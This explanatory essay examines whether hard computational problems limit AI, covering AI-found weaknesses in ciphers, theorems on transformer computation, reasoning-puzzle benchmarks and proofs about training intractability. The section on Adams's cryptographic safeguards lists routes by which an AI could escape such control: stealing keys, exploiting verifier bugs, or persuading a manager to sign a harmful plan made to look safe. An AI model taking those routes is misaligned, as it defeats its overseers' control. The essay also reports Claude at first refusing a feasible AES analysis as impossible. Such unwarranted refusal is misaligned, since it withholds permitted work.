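1. The receiver starts with a secret list in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, such as 1, 3, 5, 11.
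2. The receiver disguises the list by multiplying each number by 7 and keeping the remainder after division by 23. The public list is then 7, 21, 12, 8.
3. To send the bits 1010, the sender adds the first and third public numbers and sends the total, 19.
4. The receiver multiplies 19 by 10, which undoes the disguise, and takes the remainder after division by 23. The result is 6, which can only be 1 + 5, so the first and third bits are ones.

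In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time way to break the cipher, even though an eavesdropper seemed to face a hard Subset Sum problem when the list had a hundred numbers. The disguised lists were not hard instances of Subset Sum, which is still NP-complete.

The security proofs that cryptographers publish are reductions. They show that anyone who could break a system could also solve some other problem, whose hardness is itself a conjecture. The evidence for such a conjecture is that capable people have tried for years to solve the problem and failed. The evidence for the exponential time hypothesis was similar before AI refuted it.

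### HAWK and weakened AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher involved was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

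The attack lowered the expected number of steps needed to find a key for HAWK-256, the smallest size, from 2^64 to 2^38. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take 52 years to achieve the same speedup, a factor of about 67 million. But HAWK-256 was only a challenge for attackers to practise on, according to The Hacker News (2026). The sizes meant for use were HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which remain impractical to break.

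The new attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June. They withdrew the scheme the morning after Anthropic published the attack, according to Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter.

Claude also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds. At first it refused to try, on the grounds that progress on such a well-studied cipher was impossible. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, which is like shortening the key by 8 to 10 bits. The attack is still impractical because the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a million years at 10^18 messages a second. The full ten-round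 cipher is unaffected.

Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct, but they could check the HAWK attack by running it. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) likewise notes that anyone can test a complete attack by seeing whether the code recovers keys, while checking a small speedup to an attack that nobody can run is much harder. Claude has also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Designers include extra rounds so that advances like this don't endanger the full cipher.

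### Factoring records

RSA-260 and RSA-896 are two of the numbers that the company behind RSA published as factoring challenges. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, and RSA-896 has 896 bits. Both had been factored by September 2026, 16 days apart, and Claude helped factor RSA-896.

Neither result required a better algorithm. The previous record, from 2020, was an 829-bit number. Factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, with the work spread over many machines. By the formula for the number field sieve, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work, which a large data centre could do in a few months. A 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. AI can help people write and run factoring programs, but only a much better algorithm could reduce the work by that much.

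### The lattice results of 30 November

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve systems in polynomial time, so NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum attacks. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use structured lattices, which follow a repeating pattern, to keep keys short. ML-KEM already protects connections in most web browsers, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

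On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, had begun examining the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks is fixed. This grows far more slowly than exponential time.

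Both standards use n = 256. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the formula would give 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which would be alarming. But CIRG estimates that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest standard sizes. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far out of reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so they don't grow in the way that favors the new algorithm.

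CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than this attack requires. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on these systems for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

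### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, on 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithms, and judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

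The NSA used stronger language in a separate release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The two messages are compatible, because an attack that is impractical today could still expose data that must stay secret for decades. The NSA also told operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency did not say anyone had broken these methods, and that it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap.

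On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

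Everything more specific is rumour or inference. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the main claims:

- Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems are affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers.
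- The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

Cryptographers consider a system broken if any attack is significantly faster than the best one its designers allowed for. An attack that reduced the work for a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would count, although the machine in the earlier table would still need 40,000 years to run it. An attack that took 2^60 steps would be an emergency. Nothing published shows which kind the companies found, so the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the NSA did. More details may be slow to appear. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' research on cryptography and wants to see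 future findings first.

### How the evidence bears on the argument

Exhaustive search for a 128-bit key is as impossible as it was before 2026. In HAWK and the weakened AES, Claude found ways to avoid part of the search, and the factoring records involved numbers far smaller than those used in practice. The argument that hard problems limit AI is sound for a problem that really requires exhaustive search, because greater intelligence would make almost no difference.

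Experts have been less reliable at identifying which problems require exponential time. Anthropic mentions SIKE, another candidate in NIST's process, which researchers broke without AI in an hour on a laptop. An AI has now found a weakness that two years of expert review had missed, at a cost of about $100,000, and companies have confirmed weaknesses in systems that people use every day. Forecasters should therefore put less trust in a hardness conjecture supported mainly by failed human attempts to refute it, especially if few people have tried.

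If strong AI models try for months to break a cipher and fail, that is a better reason to trust it than human review alone. Outsiders can use this evidence only if companies report failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG has asked companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent.

### Adams's proposal for safeguards

Complexity theory has strong theorems, but none of them shows that a cipher in everyday use is secure. Cryptographers rely on conjectures that AI is now good at testing. Adams, who proposed surrounding AI with barriers made of hard problems, was therefore too confident in writing that serious people mostly don't worry about AI making cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice".

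His proposal is still useful for some purposes. Suppose a chemical plant's control system accepts only commands with a digital signature, and only the human managers hold the signing key. If the signature scheme is sound, an AI without the key could not forge a command by trying every possibility, however intelligent it was. Engineers could guard against a flaw in the scheme by requiring two signatures based on different mathematical problems. If, for illustration, each scheme had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. The true figure would probably be higher, since an AI that can break one scheme is more likely to be able to break the other. CIRG recommends combining schemes and making each one easy to replace.

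But an AI could take control of the plant without attacking the mathematics, by stealing the key, exploiting a bug in the software that checks signatures, or persuading a manager to sign. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier found programmers' mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, which no hardness theorem could have prevented. A signature also shows only who approved a command, so it gives no protection if a manager approves a harmful plan that the AI has made look safe.

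The safeguard is also difficult to test. Engineers would judge its strength by the attacks that people and existing AI models had tried, but it would have to hold against a new model that might be better at finding attacks than any of them. Adams acknowledges that he has no exact correspondence between cryptography and AI safety. Hard problems can protect particular secrets and permissions, but a system that contains an AI would also need secure software, careful people and a way to judge whether the actions they approve are safe.

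## How much a language model can compute

Another argument for limits on AI starts from how language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the network and the length of the text so far, but not on how hard the next token is to work out. A model that has to answer at once therefore can't spend longer on a hard question than on an easy one of the same length.

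### Computation per token

Marcus (2023), in *LLMs and computation complexity*, illustrated the limits on a language model's computation with two sentences to complete. One is "The richest country in North America is the United States of ...", which takes almost no computation. Completing the other requires applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles text, to "abc123" 500 times in a row. SHA-1 has 80 rounds, and each needs the result of the one before, so the answer takes 40,000 consecutive rounds. Marcus concluded that no large language model could complete the second sentence, and saw this as a reason to worry less about an AI catastrophe in the near future.

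Marcus estimates that a model does about n^2 work to produce n tokens, so it can't solve problems that need more work than that. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted 100 numbers correctly. It squared a 3 × 3 matrix correctly when it could write out the steps, but got every entry wrong when it couldn't. When Marcus asked for four numbers from a list that added up to a target, GPT-4 gave three from the list and one that wasn't on it.

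The failures are weak evidence for the estimate. Multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes only 27 multiplications, and a list of 50 numbers, the length Marcus used, has 230,300 possible groups of four. A large model performs billions of operations per token, which is plenty for either task. The model presumably failed because it had not learned how to use those operations for these tasks.

One commenter objected that the limit rises with the size of the network, so a big enough model could do all 500 rounds of scrambling in one go. Marcus accepted this and compared it to a person who can multiply numbers up to 20 mentally but needs paper for larger ones. Another commenter noted that a person with limited time to think also does a limited amount of computation.

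In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) turned the argument into a theorem. They estimated that a model performs about N^2 × d operations on an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. They found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether the input was a question about renewable energy or an arithmetic riddle. According to their theorem, if a prompt contains a task of complexity n^3 or higher, with n below N, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate", meaning that its answer is either wrong or right only by accident. They extended this to AI agents and argued that one agent can't in general check another's work on such tasks.

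The proof doesn't establish this because it relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more than n^2 steps, but not that every problem with a familiar n^3 method does. The theorem it is meant to prove also sets no minimum problem size, so it would cover multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications. The formula N^2 × d also greatly underestimates the work for short inputs. For Llama-3.2-3B, where d = 3,072, it gives under 900,000 operations for 17 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number that Sikka and Sikka measured.

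As an example of checking an answer, one paper uses confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, which it says requires comparing about 10^17 routes. The paper assumes there are no shortcuts, but the Held–Karp method finds the shortest tour in under half a second.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

The argument is sounder when based on the number of consecutive steps instead of total operations. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This result holds for transformers whose internal numbers have about log n bits of precision when the input has n tokens, which is enough to record a position in the text.

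TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with the following properties can solve:

- The number of layers of gates stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows only polynomially with the input.
- Each gate can read any number of bits at once, and tests whether the number of ones among them reaches a set threshold.

A single gate of this kind can decide a vote among a million people. A few layers can sort a list or multiply two long numbers. But these circuits seem unable to carry out long chains of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a magician hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs n times. Following the ball is easy one swap at a time. Theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can find the ball for every n, though nobody has proved this.

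Transformers fit into this class because each layer mostly adds and averages numbers from many tokens, and a few layers of threshold gates can do the same calculations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be converted into a circuit with a fixed number of layers. The same design lets many processors work on a text in parallel, which makes transformers practical to train at huge scale. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

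Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that such a transformer can't solve includes SAT, but also solving systems of linear equations, which ordinary programs do in polynomial time. Each entry depends on an unproven conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that whether TC⁰ equals P is still an open question. The limits are also asymptotic, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer might solve the same problems easily on small inputs. Nor do the limits explain GPT-4's mistakes in multiplying matrices and finding four numbers with a given sum, since both problems are in TC⁰.

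### How written reasoning changes the limit

Most current models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can write down where the ball is after each swap and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps slightly idealised transformers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table combines their results with those in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

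| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also any task that needs one pass through the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as following the ball |
| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The difficulty is working out what is on the machine's tape, since the transformer has no tape. Suppose the machine writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The transformer adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, to find that the machine is one cell to the right of where it started. It then looks up what the machine wrote when it was last in that cell, which was 0 in the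 second step.

The result for a polynomial number of tokens means that the theory places no special limit on language models that reason in writing. If P ≠ NP, they can't solve NP-hard problems with a polynomial number of tokens, but no ordinary computer can solve those problems in polynomial time either.

Sikka and Sikka gave two reasons for doubting that written reasoning would overcome their limit. The first, that each step still has bounded complexity, is the weaker one, because the same is true of any computer, and long computations consist of many such steps. The second is that models can't write enough tokens. If a model needed 100 tokens for each round of SHA-1, Marcus's example would take 4 million tokens, or more than four days at 10 tokens a second. A laptop does the same calculation in under a millisecond. Marcus compared this way of computing to "building a humanoid robot and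 teaching it to use an abacus" after watching GPT-4 write out a small matrix product.

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal settings. Whether training would find those settings is a separate question.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of steadily increasing size. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without written reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to list every move and could not use other programs. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each tried every puzzle size 25 times.

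| Puzzle | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | Around n = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents | 11 when n = 3 | Mostly from n = 3 |
| Blocks World: rearrange n stacked blocks | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

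On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little or no difference. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

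*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the models received a zero for failing to find one. In the Tower of Hanoi, writing out each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

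Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Models had already failed the river crossing with three pairs of travellers. On the eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before running out of tokens. This is a good answer to the objection that output limits caused the failures, because a model that only stopped early would have made no wrong move.

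A small, steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 5 disks in 73% of attempts, 8 disks in 8%, and 10 disks in 0.003%. The results therefore don't prove that the models hit a barrier at eight disks. A steady error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

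### Long answers and long searches

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player may move only the top disk of a stack and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. This takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, which works out to 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

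Solving the Tower of Hanoi requires no search. The player moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle on every odd-numbered move, and makes the only legal move of another disk on every even-numbered move. The player can also work out which disk moves at step k without playing the earlier moves. Counting from the smallest, the disk's number is one plus the number of times that 2 divides k. For example, 700,000 can be halved five times before it becomes odd, so move 700,000 shifts disk 6.

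Lawsen contrasts this with Blocks World, where solutions are short but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so the difficulty lies in the search rather than the length of the answer.

| Task | Length of the answer | Finding the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with n disks | 2^n − 1 moves | A simple rule gives each move |
| Shortest plan for n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | NP-hard |
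| 3-SAT with n variables | n values | Up to about 1.307^n steps |

Sikka and Sikka cite Apple's results on the Tower of Hanoi as support for their theorem, because the puzzle takes exponential time. It takes that long only because the list of moves is exponentially long. Greater intelligence can't shorten the list and isn't needed to find the next move.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to complete the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They gave each move to a separate call to the model, with a prompt that contained only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. It counted each remaining answer as a vote and kept asking until one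 answer was three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999, the chance of completing the puzzle without voting is about 1 in 10^456. With k = 3, a vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. In practice, errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the vote still picked the correct move.

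The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the number of moves still doubles with each added disk, so 30 disks would take at least a thousand times as many calls as 20. Meyerson and colleagues recall the legend of monks moving 64 disks, a task that would take about 585 billion years.

The experiment shows that language models can avoid the collapse Apple reported if a system checks their work. It doesn't show that they can do hard searches, because the prompt supplied the strategy. Voting works only if the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. For a hard SAT formula, nobody knows a rule that reliably gives the next variable its correct value, so extra votes wouldn't help.

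### Tests on NP-hard puzzles in 2026

In the spring of 2026, models still did badly on many puzzles that require search. *TopoBench* (2026) reported in March that accuracy fell sharply from easy to hard puzzles, even for the strongest models it tested, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), published in May, found that all but the best eight models scored below 50% on graph colouring. Its hardest problems were difficult because of their structure, not their size.

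Newer models did much better on some of these tasks. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) used very hard Sudokus, a Sudoku variant called Snowflake, and shortest-path mazes. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each tried 200 puzzles of each type and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each tried 50 of each type. They solved almost all the hard Snowflake puzzles, in under a minute each, though these came from a different version of the generator than the April ones.

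In the mazes, the October models often found a path longer than the shortest one, doing so 14 to 21 times per model. Finding a shortest path is in P, and a standard program does it almost instantly, whereas Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete. The complexity class was therefore a poor guide to which puzzles were hard for these models.

A more systematic comparison found that a problem's complexity class does matter on average. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) tested twelve models on NP-complete problems, each paired with a related problem in P. Every model did worse on the NP-complete versions, by 9 to 54 percentage points. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.4% of them and 94.4% of the problems in P. These scores don't measure how the models' work would grow with problem size, so we can't tell from them whether the models face exponential growth or simply make more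 mistakes on unfamiliar searches.

### Writing and running programs

When a model can run programs, the limit on computation per token matters much less. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long whether the puzzle has 3 disks or 20, and a laptop can print the million or so moves for 20 disks in seconds. Sikka and Sikka measured about 6 billion operations per token for a small language model, so the model needs over 60 billion operations to write a single ten-token move, while the program needs perhaps a few dozen.

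Marcus had already identified writing code as the most promising way round the limit. In the four-number test, GPT-4 wrote a suitable program and presented four numbers as its output, although it had no way to run it. The numbers added up to the target, apparently by luck, but the program found a different set when Marcus ran it. Models with access to a computer can now run their programs and read the real output. They can also call existing software, such as SAT solvers.

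Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning. They compare the tests to a maths exam in which students must work by hand although software could give the answers. Excluding tools is reasonable for their question, but a test of what an AI system can achieve should include the tools it will have.

Letting a language model run programs doesn't change how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If a program takes 2^n steps on an input of size n, a machine a thousand times faster adds only about 10 to the largest n it can handle. A program that tries every 128-bit key takes just as long whether a language model or a person wrote it. Like a human programmer, the model can avoid that growth only by finding a better algorithm or changing the task.

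## Whether building or improving an AI is itself intractable

Hardness could also limit AI at an earlier stage, by making a highly capable AI intractable to build. What such an AI could compute would then hardly matter, because nobody would ever have one. Theorists have been proving hardness results about making AI since the 1980s, starting with very small neural networks. A related argument is that people can build AI, but each improvement is so much harder than the last that progress must stall.

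### Training a network with three nodes

Training a neural network means setting its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that it gives the right output for a set of examples. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proved that this is hard even for a tiny network. The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two nodes read all the inputs, and a third reads the outputs of those two. Each node multiplies what it reads by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit all the examples is NP-complete.

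The proof is a reduction from a problem called set splitting. Suppose a teacher has a list of cliques and wants to divide a class between two rooms so that no clique ends up all in one room. With three pupils and the cliques {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the reduction gives each pupil one input and creates these examples:

- The input 000 should give +1.
- Each single pupil (100, 010 and 001) should give −1.
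- Each clique (110 and 011) should give +1.

The inputs are corners of a cube, and each of the first two nodes makes a flat cut through it. The network fits the examples if the two cuts remove all the −1 corners and none of the +1 corners. A cut that removes both 100 and 010 but keeps 000 also removes 110, because the weights of pupils 1 and 2 add up. So no single cut can remove every member of a clique, and the teacher can put the pupils removed by one cut in one room and the rest in the other. Here one cut removes 010 and the other removes 100 and 001, so pupil 2 goes in one room and pupils 1 and 3 in the other. Six further examples, on three extra inputs, stop the network from fitting the data in any other way.

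Training can still be hard when some errors are allowed. Stephen Judd had shown in 1987 that, for a wider range of networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network can get even two-thirds of the examples right with any choice of weights. Networks without abrupt thresholds can also be hard to train. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved a similar result for three nodes whose output changes continuously, although they noted that training takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

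### Why networks train well all the same

Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights, partly because they choose the network, whereas the theorem fixes it in advance. Blum and Rivest gave an example. In one variant of their network, the third node tests whether the outputs of the other two differ, and training is again NP-complete. But the outputs differ exactly when one node's total is above its threshold and the other's is below, so that subtracting each threshold from its total and multiplying the results gives a negative number. Expanding that product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single node that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore do the same job, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For a problem with 100 inputs, the single node needs 5,050 inputs.

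Fitting the examples is trivial if the network is large enough. The network can have one node for each positive example, with weights that make the node respond to that input alone, and a final node that answers +1 if any of them responds. Finding these weights requires no search. This network only memorises its examples, so it would be useless on new ones, but it shows that the hardness depends on having few nodes. Many image classifiers are also large enough to fit all their training data exactly, though large language models usually are not.

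The theorem is also about the worst case. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, count it among the formal barriers that made early AI fragile, but they stress that it doesn't make every practical training problem hard. Photographs and sentences don't encode set-splitting puzzles. Engineers also don't need a perfect fit. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and stop when the network is good enough. The evidence that this works so well on large networks is mostly empirical, and nobody has a complete theory of why it does.

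### A theorem about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a more ambitious proof about general AI: that making an AI with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, whatever method engineers use. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly.

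They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. A situation is a string of n bits, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

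The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is 1/n, a program for 1,000-bit situations needs to be right only 50.1% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, and the probability of success can also be tiny, under the same condition.

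Other assumptions also favour Ingenia. Her data are assumed to contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Human cognition is also assumed to be a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task, so their difficulties would be at least as great as hers.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a size limit k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program within the limit predicts y from x perfectly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.

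1. Suppose a learning method M solved Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and run M on samples several times.
3. Test each program that M produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will probably find one that beats a coin toss, and if none exists, M can't. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. So no such M exists, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

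### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point is step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D stands for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial data of a Perfect-vs-Chance instance. Step 4 would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction.

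If D can be anything, the proof is sound but shows only that no method learns every pattern a program can generate. Theorists had known this for decades. The outputs of a good cipher, for example, look random to anyone without the key.

Guerzhoy also showed that the proof would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. The proof uses no facts about humans, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no program can learn to classify them. Programs have done so successfully since 2012. One could also conclude that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although a few examples are enough to learn the rule.

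The claim that Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one fails for the same reason. Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier by removing errors from the data, but harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. The proof assumes, without argument, premise 3 of the general argument about hard problems and AI, that real instances are as hard as the worst ones.

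The argument might be repaired by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper, so the data may contain patterns as hard to learn as any program's. Guerzhoy answers that the data might also include the intermediate steps, or code for the same algorithm, and either could make learning easy. Nobody can learn to predict how messages will look when encrypted with a secret key, but an AI doesn't have to do that to be as capable as a human.

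Any repair would also have to define human behaviour mathematically and allow for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. For example, convolutional networks, which are used to recognise images, look for the same shapes in every part of a picture. Such a preference can make a learning problem easy even if a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy correctly argues that this theorem doesn't show that engineers can't build human-level AI, but doesn't claim to have proved that they can. A more careful write-up wouldn't be enough to close the gap in the proof.

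In a later paper, Van Rooij and Guest again called the approximation of human cognition intractable, and warned psychologists against using AI models in place of people in experiments. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes their view that such research can never adequately replace the study of human thought. The warning may well be good advice even without the theorem, since a model can be highly capable and still differ from people in ways that would mislead a psychologist.

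### Human brains and current models as tests

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists, but claim that it is hard to find. An impossibility proof is suspect if it also rules out something that exists, but the existence of human brains is not enough to refute a claim about the difficulty of finding a program. Brains do show that matter can produce human-level intelligence, and that the instructions for growing it are fairly compact, since the human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes (although it works only inside a living cell).

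Evolution produced human intelligence without any insight. This would be strong evidence that the search is manageable if evolution were likely to succeed, but it may have been lucky. A contributor to LessWrong has argued that if the universe is big enough, intelligence will arise somewhere by chance, and only those places will contain anyone to wonder about it. Other contributors replied that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are also quite intelligent and are not close relatives of humans. That makes it less likely that the early steps were flukes, but it isn't evidence about the last step, from ape to human, which has happened only once.

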